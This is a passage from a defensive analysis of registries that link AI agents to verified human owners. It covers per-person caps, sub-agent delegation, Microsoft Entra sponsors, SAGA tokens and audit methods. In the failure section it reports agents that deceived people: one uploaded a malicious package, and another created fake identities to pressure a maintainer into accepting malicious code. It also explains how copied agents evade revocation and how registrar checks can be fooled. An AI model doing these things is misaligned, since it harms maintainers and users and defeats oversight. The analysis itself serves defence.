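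A separate allowance for each organisation seems better. It could start at, say, 20 agents and grow when the organisation provides evidence of its size, such as tax or payroll records, or pays a deposit that it would lose after serious abuse. The registrar should count subsidiaries with their parent company, or a group with ten subsidiaries would get ten allowances. The registrar should also show the organisation's name on every entry, so that a review site can count reviews from 200 agents of one hotel chain as one opinion.

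Even when a person registers no more agents than the limit allows, someone must be responsible for each one. Palo Alto Networks' *The Moltbook Case and How We Need to Think about Agent Security* recommends that companies tie each agent to a human owner, a team or a service. A team or a service is convenient because it remains in place when an employee leaves, but if no person is listed as well, everyone on the team may assume that someone else is watching the agent.

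Some individuals also have good reasons to exceed the cap, such as a developer who wants to compare forty versions of a calendar agent. The registrar could offer a test area with no cap, where agents can contact only other test agents. For agents that deal with the public, it could raise the cap for people who give their legal name or have gone a year without an upheld complaint. The higher cap should still be modest, because an attacker can also wait a year.

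People will also want to replace old agents. If the cap counts only active agents, someone could register a spam agent, retire it an hour later and register another. The registrar can prevent this by also limiting new registrations, for example by allowing each person three active agents and six new registrations a month.

An agent can use up its owner's allowance by mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* describes a post in which an agent admits registering a second account after forgetting about the first. Under a limit of one agent per person, a forgotten entry would stop the owner from registering another. Owners should be able to see all their entries in one place and remove any they don't recognise or no longer need.

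For a public registry of personal agents, a cap of three to five per person seems a sensible start. That covers separate agents for calendar, e-mail and travel, with perhaps some room for more, and the registrar can raise the cap later if many honest owners ask. Lowering it would be harder, because the registrar would have to tell people which of their agents to give up.

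## Deciding what to do when agents create or copy agents

A cap of five agents per person is hard to apply until the registrar decides what counts as an agent. Alice's travel agent might start one sub-agent to compare flights and another to compare hotels, and both might shut down ten minutes later. If each needed a registry entry, one trip would use up much of her allowance. But if sub-agents never needed entries, a single entry could cover a thousand programs that outsiders can't tell apart.

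Microsoft gives companies a test that would work for other registries too. An agent should have its own identity if investigators may need to attribute an action to it, if someone needs to switch it off separately, or if it has its own job. An expenses agent that Alice keeps for years clearly qualifies. A sub-agent that compares flights for ten minutes has its own job, but registering it would otherwise add little because Alice can stop it by stopping its parent.

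The registrar can forbid each kind of new agent, let it inherit the parent agent's owner and limits, or require a human to approve it again, for example by touching a hardware key.

| New agent | Forbid it | Let it inherit | Require a fresh human act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived sub-agent | Rules out many useful systems | Fast, and the owner answers for it | May take longer than the task |
| Lasting agent with its own keys | The owner can't use automatic setup at all | One approval can grow into a large population | Takes a few seconds, and the owner knows about each agent |
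| Copy of a registered agent | Hard to enforce, because the registrar can't see copies | All copies share one allowance but look identical | Too slow for copies that start automatically |
| Agent handed to a new owner | People may share passwords instead | The old owner answers for an agent someone else controls | The new owner accepts responsibility |

The best rule is to let short-lived sub-agents inherit their parent agent's human verification but require a person to approve each lasting one. If the travel agent sets up a permanent expenses agent, the expenses agent could still be filing claims next year, when Alice has forgotten the trip. A company that adds dozens of agents a week could approve a batch in advance, with the number and the permissions fixed, rather than approving each agent separately.

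The right rule for a copy depends on who made it. If a company runs twenty replicas of a booking agent, Microsoft recommends that they all share one identity, because separate identities would add work without improving audits or access control. The registry then can't show which replica made a booking, but the company's own systems may be able to. Otsuka and colleagues describe SPIFFE, a standard for giving each running process a short-lived certificate without enrolling it individually. But a registrar should forbid agents from copying themselves onto strangers' computers, even though enforcement is difficult.

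When Alice sells her travel agent to Bob, he should register it himself with new keys. If it stayed registered to her, she would be responsible for his bookings. SAGA already effectively requires a new registration, because the agent's identifier begins with the owner's e-mail address. The registrar should cancel the old keys at the same time, in case Alice kept a copy of the agent.

### How Microsoft lets software create agents

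Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which is now generally available, lets software create agent identities as long as each request names someone accountable. This allows organisations to create very large numbers of agents. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its product for managing agents, since May. If a person had to spend five minutes on each agent, the work would occupy about 2,000 people for a year. Agents on connected outside platforms, such as Salesforce's and Amazon's, now receive an Entra identity automatically.

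In Microsoft's system, every agent identity comes from a blueprint, a template for agents of one type. Microsoft describes the blueprint as itself an identity, which can only create and remove agent identities in a company's directory. It also holds the credentials that its agents use to log in. An administrator who disables a blueprint therefore stops all its agents from logging in, but anyone who steals its credentials may be able to act as any of them.

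Microsoft documents the procedure for creating an agent identity:

1. A service uses the blueprint's credentials to obtain an access token.
2. It sends a request with the new agent's name, the blueprint's ID and the ID of at least one sponsor, the user or group accountable for the agent.
3. Entra creates the identity.
4. The service deletes the identity when the agent is no longer needed.

A person might trigger the request by pressing a button, but none of the steps requires a person to act. An agent that coordinates others can create a temporary identity for a single session and delete it afterwards. Microsoft also offers a setup in which an AI coding agent creates the blueprint, configures its credentials and creates the agent identities.

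Microsoft automatically gives every blueprint in a company's directory the power to create agents, and administrators cannot revoke it without disabling or removing the blueprint there. Each blueprint can create up to 250 agents. A company that uses a temporary identity for each session should find out whether deleted identities count towards that limit, because if they do, it could run out within a day.

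Since November 2026, any user can create a blueprint unless an administrator turns the setting off, according to Topedia Blog's *Control who can create agent blueprints in Microsoft Entra* (2026). Employees may also see a consent page when they first sign in to an outside company's agent. Accepting it adds that agent's blueprint to the directory, and the agent can then create identities. Accepting one page could lead to 250 agents, and four blueprints could lead to 1,000 unless another quota applied. Most companies should probably turn the setting off and let administrators review requests for outside agents.

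#### Owners and sponsors

Microsoft uses "owner" for a technical administrator, not for the person an agent is registered to. The sponsor is closer to what a registry usually means by an owner. Microsoft gives the two roles different powers:

| | Owner, in Microsoft's sense | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Required when software creates an agent? | No | Yes |
| Who or what can have the role? | A user or a piece of software | A user or an allowed group |
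| Can change the sponsors? | Yes | Yes |
| Can disable the agent? | Yes | Yes |
| Can re-enable it? | Yes | No |

The last row reflects a recent change. In older documentation, sponsors could re-enable agents themselves, but they now need an owner or an administrator to do it, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation.

Because an owner can be software, a program could replace the sponsor with somebody else or re-enable an agent that the sponsor had just switched off. There are good reasons to let software manage agents, but a company should at least alert a person whenever software does either.

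If a signed-in user creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, Entra makes that user the sponsor, unless they hold an Agent ID administrator role. If the user names somebody else, Entra does not also add the user. When software creates an agent with no user present, it must name one or more users or allowed groups as sponsors.

Two types of group can sponsor an agent: Microsoft 365 groups with hand-picked members, and groups whose members the directory selects by a rule, such as everyone in the sales department. Ordinary security groups with hand-picked members do not qualify, and neither do groups that can hold administrator roles. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) explains that searches for the people responsible for an agent must run quickly and reliably, so the restriction has little to do with accountability.

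Every member of a sponsoring group has a sponsor's powers, so a group of 300 may leave nobody feeling responsible. If a rule selects the group's members by department, renaming the department could also leave the group empty. A company can prevent both problems by requiring at least one named person as a sponsor alongside any group. It should also check whether Entra would accept an agent as a sponsor. Agents can have their own user accounts, for instance to use a mailbox, and Microsoft's list of allowed sponsors does not expressly exclude those accounts.

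The sponsor requirement covers only agents created from a blueprint. Microsoft warns that AI coding assistants often register an agent as a standard application, which has no sponsor. It supplies a paragraph of instructions that developers can add to the assistant's configuration file. This should help, but an assistant may not follow written instructions, so a company should also search its directory for agents registered as standard applications.

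### A sponsor may never have agreed

Suppose a script creates a stock-checking agent for each of a retailer's 120 shops. The developer entered Priya's user ID as the sponsor because she managed the trial. She has since moved to another team and is on holiday when the script runs. Entra can check that the ID belongs to a user, and it creates the 120 identities.

One of the agents then orders 40,000 umbrellas. Anyone who searches for the person responsible will find Priya, who has never heard of the agent. The retailer can use her name to decide whom to ask first, but it isn't evidence that she agreed to anything.

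Adding a sponsor by hand has the same weakness. In Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*, an administrator or owner searches for a user, selects them and clicks "Add". The procedure has no step for the new sponsor to accept. An existing sponsor can also change the sponsors, so Priya could pass all 120 agents to a colleague who hasn't agreed either.

A registrar could add a confirmation step:

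1. It creates the entry as pending, with no permissions.
2. It sends the proposed sponsor the agent's name, purpose, permissions and expiry date, and the name of the account that asked for it.
3. The sponsor logs in again and accepts or declines, ideally by touching a hardware key.
4. The registrar stores the answer with its date and the exact permissions the sponsor saw.
5. If the sponsor doesn't answer within three days, the registrar deletes the entry. If anyone later asks for wider permissions, the sponsor has to confirm again.

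Priya could have declined and explained that she had moved. If she had accepted, the retailer would have evidence that she knew what the agents could do. The step would also catch a mistyped ID, because the wrong person would receive the message before the agent could do anything.

With 120 messages to answer, she might soon stop reading them, so it would be better to send her one request for the whole batch, such as "up to 120 stock-checking agents that can read stock levels but not place orders, until March 31". The software could then create agents within those limits without asking her again. She might well notice if the request included permission to place orders.

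Microsoft has some similar checks, but they involve a different person or come later. It recommends that an administrator verify the sponsor when an agent goes into production. The administrator might notice that Priya has changed teams, but can't agree on her behalf. Microsoft also advises companies to have sponsors confirm every six to twelve months that each agent is still needed, and *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* lists a preview feature for periodic reconfirmation. An agent could run for months before its sponsor is first asked to confirm. Asking the same question on the first day, before the agent has any permissions, would mostly solve this problem.

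### Copies and shared keys in SAGA

Entra allows software to create agents but requires a name for each one. SAGA won't register an agent created by another agent, but this doesn't stop the new agent from running. Syros and colleagues consider two ways an unregistered agent could get a registered agent's keys and tokens. A registered agent may copy itself, on the same device or on another user's, and give them to the copy. Or an attacker's registered agent may share them with a second agent that the attacker controls.

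In both cases the second program gets no powers beyond those of the agent whose keys it holds, and Bob can block them all with one rule.

Copying an agent doesn't raise its limits on contact either, because the registrar counts one-time keys by the agent's identifier and Bob's agent counts the requests made with each token. A hundred copies of Alice's work agent would share one allowance of 150 requests to Bob's agent.

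A stolen token is useless without the matching keys. In one attack that Syros and colleagues ran, a malicious agent presented a token that the victim had issued to a different agent. Each token contains the access control key of the agent it was issued to, so the victim detected the mismatch and closed the connection. A copied agent that has its parent's token and private keys would pass this check. In another test, an agent with a valid token connected, as expected, and could keep making requests until the token expired or reached its request limit.

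A copy can still approach everyone who allows contact from its parent, so if forty people allow 150 requests each, the total is 6,000. It can also do anything that needs no registry, such as posting on websites that don't check the registry. The record of a harmful message would identify Alice's agent, but not whether the original or a copy on a stranger's computer had sent it. If the attacker rented an agent's keys to ten customers, the registry would show only the attacker's name for everything they did.

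A copy can also survive an attempt to stop the original. If Alice uninstalls her agent, a copy on another machine still has the keys. She also has to deactivate the registry entry, and even that may not stop the copy immediately. Syros and colleagues state that a shared token stops working when the owner deactivates the agent. But in their protocol, Bob's agent checks a token without contacting the registrar, so it might accept the copy's requests until the token expires or its allowed uses run out. Short-lived tokens would reduce this problem but increase traffic to the registrar.

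As a simple improvement, Bob's agent could compare the caller's network address with the one in the signed registration details. The protocol has no such step. This check would catch a copy calling from another machine but not one on Alice's laptop, and it might wrongly block Alice when she connects through a hotel network.

Locking the agent's keys in a chip would be stronger. Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce a limit of one running instance per agent without tying the agent to hardware, because anyone can copy a model's weights. A copy would not include the keys in the chip. It could still have the original machine sign messages for it, but only until Alice turned that machine off.

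### Passing authority from Alice to two sub-agents

SAGA has no way to give a sub-agent only part of its parent's authority. If the travel agent's flight sub-agent needs to contact an airline's agent, it has to either use the travel agent's keys, which give it all of the travel agent's powers, or wait for Alice to register it. A delegation chain avoids this because each party signs a statement that passes some of its authority to the next.

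Otsuka and colleagues call the main rule scope attenuation, which means that each step may narrow the permissions but never widen them. Alice might give her travel agent permission to arrange a trip, and the travel agent might then divide the work:

| | Alice to the travel agent | Travel agent to the flight sub-agent | Travel agent to the hotel sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed actions | Book flights and hotels, read her calendar | Book flights | Book hotels |
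| Spending limit | $900 | $500 | $400 |
| Valid until | Friday, 18:00 | Today, 15:00 | Today, 15:00 |
| Sub-agents it may start | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The statements have to satisfy three conditions:

```
actions(sub-agent)  ⊆  actions(travel agent)
expiry(sub-agent)   ≤  expiry(travel agent)
limit(flights) + limit(hotels)  ≤  limit(travel agent)
```

The symbol ⊆ means that every action on the left is also on the right. The third condition is easy to overlook. If the travel agent gave each of its two sub-agents a $900 limit, neither limit would exceed the travel agent's own, but together the sub-agents could spend $1,800. Limits of $500 and $400 keep the total to the $900 Alice allowed.

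When the flight sub-agent tries to book a $430 ticket, it sends the airline its own signed request and the two statements above it. The airline can check that:

- Alice signed the statement that names the travel agent's key;
- the travel agent signed the statement that names the sub-agent's key;
- the sub-agent signed the booking request;
- neither statement has expired, and the second grants no more than the first;
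- the request is for a flight and costs no more than $500;
- the registry lists the travel agent as active and links it to a verified human.

The sub-agent doesn't need a registry entry for any of this. If Alice deactivates the travel agent, the last check fails and the sub-agent loses its authority too.

The airline cannot check whether the sub-agent has already spent $450 with a competitor. Each airline would see a purchase within the limit, and Alice would pay for two tickets. The airline also can't see the hotel sub-agent's statement, so it can't confirm the third condition. A payment card with a $900 limit would solve this better than any signature, because the card company sees every purchase.

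The airline also cannot tell whether Alice wanted this flight, whether malicious text misled the travel agent before it delegated the work, or whether software used Alice's key to sign the first statement. It does learn from the statements that she has $900 to spend, which she might not want the company setting the price to know.

In Microsoft Entra, a temporary agent gets its starting permissions from its blueprint rather than from the agent that created it, so they aren't necessarily narrower than the creator's. An agent can also request more access for itself, and the request goes to approvers the company has chosen. A company that wants permissions to narrow each time one agent creates another would have to design its blueprints that way and have approvers compare each request with the creating agent's permissions.

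Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth 2.0, the usual protocol for passing on permission, handles a single step well, but that no deployed standard lets a service verify a chain of several steps. A registrar could define its own format for these chains, but each airline would have to support it.

For most personal agents, it would be simpler to let the sub-agents search and have only the travel agent book. The airline would then deal with one registered agent and check one step of delegation. Entra's tokens already support this when a user is signed in, because they identify the user as the subject and the agent as the one acting. The travel agent could also check the total price of the two bookings against Alice's $900 before paying for either.

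## How the check fails and how to notice

The rules described so far depend on five assumptions: that the person who passed the check controls the account, that no program can use the account, that the check can distinguish people from software, that agents can't operate without being registered, and that the registrar does its job. When one of these fails, the registry may look the same. Alice's name is still on the entry, marked "verified". An auditor has to look for other evidence, and what to look for depends on the assumption that failed.

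### A real person lends or sells their verification

The best evidence comes from Idena, a blockchain that launched in August 2019 and tried to give every human one account, one vote and an equal reward. Every one to three weeks, all users worldwide had to solve six picture puzzles at the same time, within two minutes. One person could therefore maintain at most two or three accounts. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) reports that bots failed to create fake accounts between the launch and May 2022.

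Some people still ended up with hundreds of Idena accounts. They got others to solve the puzzles, sometimes for pay, and took control of the secret keys. The reward was only $2 to $14 for about half an hour's work. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the roughly 15,000 accounts, or about 260 each on average, and three of them controlled about 19%. In an agent registry with a cap of five per person, an operator with 260 accounts could register about 1,300 agents, each traceable to a real person who had passed the check.

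Ohlhaver and colleagues identified the operators by examining all 31 pools (groups of accounts run together) that had ever contained more than 100 accounts. In each pool, accounts acted at the same moment or one right after another, and their rewards flowed to the operator. Transfers between pools showed that some of the 31 had the same operator. The method can't show which account holders had agreed to the arrangement, and it left out smaller pools, so 40% may be too low. The result is easier to believe because it is unflattering to Idena, which Nikulin founded and whose tokens he and Berman hold.

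A registrar can look for the same traces: accounts that log in, replace their keys or register agents within seconds of one another, and agents with different owners that all pay into one bank account.

Idena tried several remedies, with mixed results:

- It locked up a fifth of each account's rewards. Anyone with the key could withdraw them, which ended the account's verified status. A buyer therefore risked losing the account to the seller. This discouraged sales, but an operator could still rent.
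- From December 2020 it put watermarks on the puzzle screen, partly to alert people who were working for an operator. They were generally ineffective, and Idena dropped them in August 2022.
- In March 2021 it let pools operate openly, with one vote per pool. Open pools were cheaper to run, and those with more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of the network in June 2021 to 61% in May 2022. But they held only about 2.4% of the votes.

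The last result is the most useful for a registrar. Idena could not stop people from renting out their verification, but it made those accounts nearly worthless for voting by counting linked accounts as one. A registrar could likewise apply one cap and one activity limit to all accounts that share a bank account and act in coordination. This would also restrict honest people who share a bank account. Small pools, which Ohlhaver and colleagues call family pools, made up 12% to 15% of Idena, so a registrar would need staff to hear appeals from households.

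Repeating the human check helps less than it might seem to. Idena's users proved they were human every few weeks, and the operators had them repeat the check each time.

People also sell accounts that have already passed an identity check. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a Chinese-language shop that advertises TikTok accounts with completed real-name verification. A registrar should not assume that asking for an identity document will end this trade, though the advertisement doesn't prove that the accounts work.

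The operators and sellers in these cases seem to have been people. An agent with money could presumably pay for verifications too, and it would probably leave the same traces.

### An agent already holds its owner's credentials

In this case, the human check worked and Alice owns the account, but a program that has her passphrase and key registers more agents without her knowledge.

People have stolen accounts for decades, but there is little evidence that agents do it to register other agents. Wiz found 4,060 private conversations between agents in Moltbook's database, some of which contained OpenAI API keys in plain text. But these keys do not give access to a registry account, and Wiz did not report that any agent had taken over an account to register another agent.

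The registrar's logs may reveal registrations that the verified owner didn't make. If Alice's account registers three agents within four seconds, from the machine that runs her calendar agent, at an hour when she has never logged in before, she probably didn't register them herself. The registrar can also send every owner a list of their agents twice a year and ask them to mark any they don't recognise. If 2% of those who reply mark at least one, either credentials are leaking or owners are forgetting agents they registered, and the logs should help to tell which.

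A signing key that works only when someone touches the device is still the best prevention, and the device costs less than recovery. Once a program has copied Alice's key, the registrar has to cancel that key, issue a new one, and make sure the new one goes to Alice and not to the program. That usually means repeating the identity check and paying someone to handle the cases where the check fails.

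### Software passes as a person

For weak checks, the price of getting round them is public. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index of what sellers charge to receive the text-message code that a website sends to a new user. The code is supposed to confirm that a human is opening the account. The index covers more than 500 platforms in every country. The researchers identified 17 sellers, concentrated on the ten with the most traffic, and calculate the index from four of them at any one time. These are average prices for the year to July 2025:

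| Country | One phone verification | 1,000 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 |
| United States | $0.26 | $260 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 |

When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big seller and more than 90% with another. Even at the lower rate, a buyer would need only about five attempts per account.

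Phone verification for an X account cost an average of $0.10 worldwide. If one person did open 167 X accounts to claim Moltbook's "coalition_node" agents, the verifications would have cost about $17.

The University of Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules on photo identification. A comparison between countries can't separate the two, but it does suggest that stricter checks raise an attacker's costs, which are almost fifty times as high in Japan as in Britain. The rules also burden everyone who wants a phone number, including people without photo identification. $4.93 is still very little to someone who hopes to make $400 from a concert ticket.

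All these sales are evidence about human fraudsters. The official evidence on whether an agent could pass a stronger check without human help is old. In April 2025, all seven leading models tested completely failed a simple identity check in *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI expected a substantial improvement soon because better image generators had come out since the test. By summer 2025, it found that two models succeeded more than 60% of the time on 11 of its 20 sets of replication tasks, but that is a combined figure, not a score for the identity check. Models have improved a lot since then, so a registrar should not rely on the 2025 failure.

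A more recent case involves a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) describes a transcript, published by Anthropic, in which one of the company's agents had to pick the odd shape out of several and went over the same images for so long that the challenge expired. The agent was trying to open an account at PyPI, a public library of Python software, according to *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA* (Сизов, 2026). The attempt took up hundreds of pages of a 1,022-page transcript. But the puzzle only delayed the agent, since it eventually uploaded a malicious package to a public database, according to *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (Slashdot, 2026).

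This was one model in one hacking test, and a newer model might have no trouble with the same puzzle. Still, the result suggests taking a second look at an applicant who lets twenty challenges expire and then passes the twenty-first. Several applicants using the same device also deserve a second look. The registrar can limit the number of attempts, but people with poor eyesight or an old phone also need several tries, so it should offer them help from staff instead of refusing them.

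Moving to a stronger kind of evidence is the more lasting remedy, and its main cost is that it turns away more honest people.

### The agent uses another registry, or none

Even a perfect human check has no effect on an agent that never applies for registration. Some registries let agents register themselves, and most websites don't ask for a registry entry. According to Reid and colleagues, when an agent operates on the open internet, the controls on it move beyond the reach of the organisation that deployed it.

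AISI's *Incident Report* documents this failure in autonomous agents. In July 2026, an agent under test created several fake online identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into approving malicious code, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code. AISI had run its hacking challenges 122 times across seven models and found unsanctioned actions in ten runs. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so the case is poor evidence of how often agents do this in ordinary use. The incident also didn't involve an agent registry, since the agents worked through GitHub, where people and software use the same kind of account.

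The registrar can't detect unregistered agents from its own records, because they aren't in them. A service that relies on the registry has a better chance of noticing them. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 requests a day that look automated and can match 6,000 of them to registered keys. Some of the other 4,000 may come from ordinary customers with unusual browsers, but a rising share of unmatched requests would suggest that more agents are avoiding registration.

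The remedy is for services to refuse or restrict agents that have no entry in a registry with a human check, but the drawbacks of blocking agents are already visible. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, notes that security systems wrongly classify some agents as scrapers, programs that copy a site's content. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep agents out of customer accounts altogether, according to Owen (2026), in *What websites blocking AI agents means for your work*. Their customers therefore can't have an agent pay a gas bill from those accounts, even if the agent is registered.

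### The registrar or its database is compromised

Moltbook undermined its own evidence of who owned which agent. When Wiz examined the site on January 31, 2026, a key that anyone could find in the site's public code gave access to the whole database. Every agent's record included three secrets:

- its API key, with which anyone could act as the agent;
- its claim token, which a person uses to claim ownership of the agent;
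- its verification code, which the owner was supposed to post on X.

The link between an agent and its owner depended on the last two. Once strangers could read them, a claim no longer showed that the person making it owned the agent that had signed up. And because the API keys were exposed, anyone could have posted under an agent's name.

Wiz also reports that it had write access to all tables. It demonstrated this only by editing a post, but an intruder with the same access might have been able to change an agent's listed owner.

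Moltbook made its last fix three hours and twelve minutes after Wiz first contacted it. But its first fix left some data open to changes, and Wiz later found more exposed tables, including one named "identity_verifications". A registrar that has closed one hole should therefore have someone test the whole system again. Closing the holes also doesn't repair claims that people made while the holes were open. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same fault independently, so others may have found it without reporting it.

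Signs of such a leak include claims from unexpected places, two people claiming one agent, and changes of owner with no matching request in the logs. A registrar can limit the damage in advance with almost no effort by storing only hashes of its tokens and making codes expire within an hour. After a leak, it has to replace every key and ask every owner to claim their agents again. The main drawback is that some honest owners will never come back.

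#### A dishonest registrar

An insider or intruder who controls the registrar's software can do worse by skipping the human check and admitting users with no person behind them. SAGA assumes that no one gains this control, but *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* runs 16 attacks by a compromised registrar, including this one. According to the paper, recovery would be difficult because every user would have to verify again or someone would have to compare all the accounts with the identity service's data.

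The paper tests three defences. Replication runs several copies of the registrar, which have to agree before anything changes. Monitoring compares the requests that reach the registrar with what it writes to its database. In auditing, users send test requests with a known right answer and check the response.

| | Requests handled, compared with ordinary SAGA | Delay that the system adds to a task | What it depends on |
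|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAGA | 100% | 0.3 s | An honest registrar |
| Monitoring | About 95% | 0.3 s | Logs that the registrar can't alter |
| Auditing | About 85% | 0.3 s | Test users that look like real ones |
| Replication | About 1% | 2.5 s | Enough honest copies |

Replication prevents an attack instead of detecting it afterwards, and a two-second delay would be tolerable for an agent that already takes eight seconds to process a calendar task. The 1% is the main obstacle, because a registrar would need far more hardware to serve the same number of agents. The solution proposed in the paper is to replicate only the part of the registry that holds the most sensitive agents. With one part in ten replicated, the average delay was about 0.6 seconds.

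The registrar needs four copies in total to withstand one compromised copy. This protects much less if one company runs all four, because a dishonest manager could alter them all. The protection would be more convincing if four organisations each ran one copy and each copy queried the identity service itself. Replication also doesn't protect private data, since every copy can read the e-mail addresses.

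Monitoring did best in the detection test. After a brief delay, it found every attack the researchers injected. But the test didn't include attacks on the human check, so it provides little evidence about whether monitoring would catch this failure. A monitor could detect a skipped check only if its logs included the identity service's answers.

In principle, an auditor can test the human check by applying for an account with credentials that should fail and seeing whether the registrar accepts them. If the registrar skipped the check for one applicant in ten, at random, 29 test applications would have a 95% chance of exposing it. But an employee who takes bribes would skip the check only for applicants who pay, so the registrar would reject every test application and the audit would miss the bribery.

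Comparing the number of accounts opened with the number of checks billed would catch some of these cases with little work. If the registrar opened 10,000 accounts last month and the identity service charged it for 9,200 successful checks, then 800 accounts need explaining. The auditor should get the number of checks from the identity service, not from the registrar. To identify the 800 accounts, the auditor would need a record of each check, which SAGA's registrar doesn't keep.

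The evidence on registrars is uneven. Moltbook's exposure was a real case, but it came from carelessness rather than dishonesty. Researchers carried out the 16 attacks on their own copy of SAGA.

### Carrying out an audit

An auditor with access to the registrar's records can test for most of these failures in a few weeks. The tests below start with the one that depends least on knowing what has gone wrong.

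#### Trace a random sample of agents to people

The auditor, not the registrar, should draw the sample from all active agents. For each agent in the sample, the auditor contacts the listed owner in a way the agent can't intercept, such as a phone call, and asks whether the agent is theirs.

An owner's "yes" is not enough, because someone who has rented out their verification has a good reason to say it. Asking the owner to pause the agent while the auditor watches is a better test. Anyone in Idena whose operator held the only copy of their key would have failed it.

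An owner who can't be found counts as a failure until somebody finds them. Invented owners are the least likely to answer, so leaving these cases out would hide the problem the audit is meant to detect. On Moltbook, an auditor would have found a failure rate of around 14% from dead X handles alone.

Suppose the auditor traces 300 agents and a person confirms every one. The failure rate could still be above zero, because a sample can miss rare cases. If the true rate were p, the chance of drawing 300 good agents in a row would be (1 − p)^300. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

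```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099
```

The auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the agents lack a person who confirms them. For a sample with no such agents, dividing three by the sample size gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

| Agents traced | Failures | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
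| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |

Checking 300 agents at twenty minutes per owner would take one person 100 hours, or two and a half weeks. That seems reasonable for a large registry. But 1% of a million-agent registry is 10,000 agents, so a clean sample of 300 does not rule out a serious attack. The auditor should draw a separate sample of agents that can move large sums.

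#### Plot agents per person

Next, the auditor counts how many agents each person has and plots the result. An average, such as Moltbook's 88 agents per person, doesn't show how the agents are distributed. In a registry with a cap of five, most people will probably have one or two agents. A tall bar at five could mean that the cap is too low for honest users, or that operators are filling every account they control. Calling twenty of the owners in that bar should settle which explanation is right.

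The auditor should then group accounts that share a bank account, a device or a network address, and redraw the plot. A count of Idena's accounts per verified person would have looked almost perfect, at about one each. Ohlhaver and colleagues found the 23 operators only by tracing the money. Some registrars don't collect the data needed for the second plot, and collecting it reduces privacy, so the registrar might delete it after a few months.

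#### Look for bursts of registrations

A plot of registrations per minute will show bursts, and many will have innocent causes. A company may have registered all its agents at once, or a newspaper may have mentioned the registry. The auditor should look first at bursts within one account, where gaps of a second or two between registrations suggest that a program is submitting them, and then at bursts across many new accounts that share something besides their timing.

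It also helps to know when fake accounts are worth most. The University of Cambridge researchers found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram accounts and 15% for WhatsApp accounts, probably because of higher demand. They found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where an account from one country can easily post about another's election. If a registry's agents can review restaurants or buy tickets, demand for fake registrations will also rise at certain times.

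#### Time a revocation

Finally, the auditor registers a test agent, lets it contact a second agent, revokes the test agent, and measures how long other agents take to refuse it. The auditor records separate times for new and existing contacts. A new contact should fail almost at once because the registrar has to approve it. An existing contact may keep working until its token expires, which in SAGA could take much longer.

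One test on a quiet afternoon isn't enough, so the auditor should repeat it at night, on a weekend and under heavy load, and report the slowest result as well as the typical one. An agent that keeps its access for forty minutes after its owner switches it off can make 2,400 more requests at one request a second.

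## Keeping a person responsible after registration

Syros and colleagues want their rule to preserve human oversight of agents, but it does not guarantee that a person keeps overseeing an agent after registering it. An auditor knows exactly when to revoke a test agent, but Alice may have forgotten by October that she registered an AI travel agent.

In the strict sense, a human is in the loop when a person decides on each action before the software carries it out. This is how Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, uses the phrase. Looser uses also cover a person who approved the agent's existence, or who could switch it off. Registration contributes very different amounts to these three roles:

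| Role | Example | What registration contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Approving that an agent exists | Alice registers a travel agent | Secures this, as long as no software can use her credentials |
| Approving particular actions | Alice agrees to pay a hotel $1,850 | Nothing |
| Being able to stop the agent | Alice deactivates it on Thursday | Records who may do so, but not whether they are paying attention |

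The rule does not keep humans in the loop in the strict sense. Alice can register the agent on Monday and be asleep when it pays for the hotel. A registrar that wants people to stay involved has to give them duties after registration.

### Confirming that an agent is still wanted

A person's approval of an agent's existence can become outdated. SAGA never requires Alice to confirm that she still wants her travel agent, so an entry made in January looks the same three years later.

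A registrar can ask the person every six or twelve months whether she is still responsible for the agent, as Microsoft advises companies to do. It then has to decide what happens if she doesn't answer. Microsoft's access packages, which bundle permissions for an agent, handle this well. Microsoft notifies the sponsor when a package is about to expire. The sponsor can request an extension, which starts a new approval; otherwise the access ends.

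Microsoft also has a preview policy for idle agents. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, it sends a notice after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. This should clear out many forgotten agents with little effort, but it misses agents that keep working after nobody wants them. An expenses agent that files a claim every Friday will never look idle, even if the employee whose claims it files left last year. A registrar should also track when the owner last did something, such as logging in or confirming the agent.

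The confirmation has to come from the owner, ideally through a touch on a hardware key, because an agent that reads the owner's inbox could renew its own registration by clicking an e-mailed link.

### Approving particular actions

For an action with serious consequences, the owner's approval of the agent is not enough. Gervais (2026), in *What proof of human presence must mean*, argues that biometric verification has to establish that a human is present and link deliberate approval to specific actions. For the $1,850 hotel payment, the evidence would have to show:

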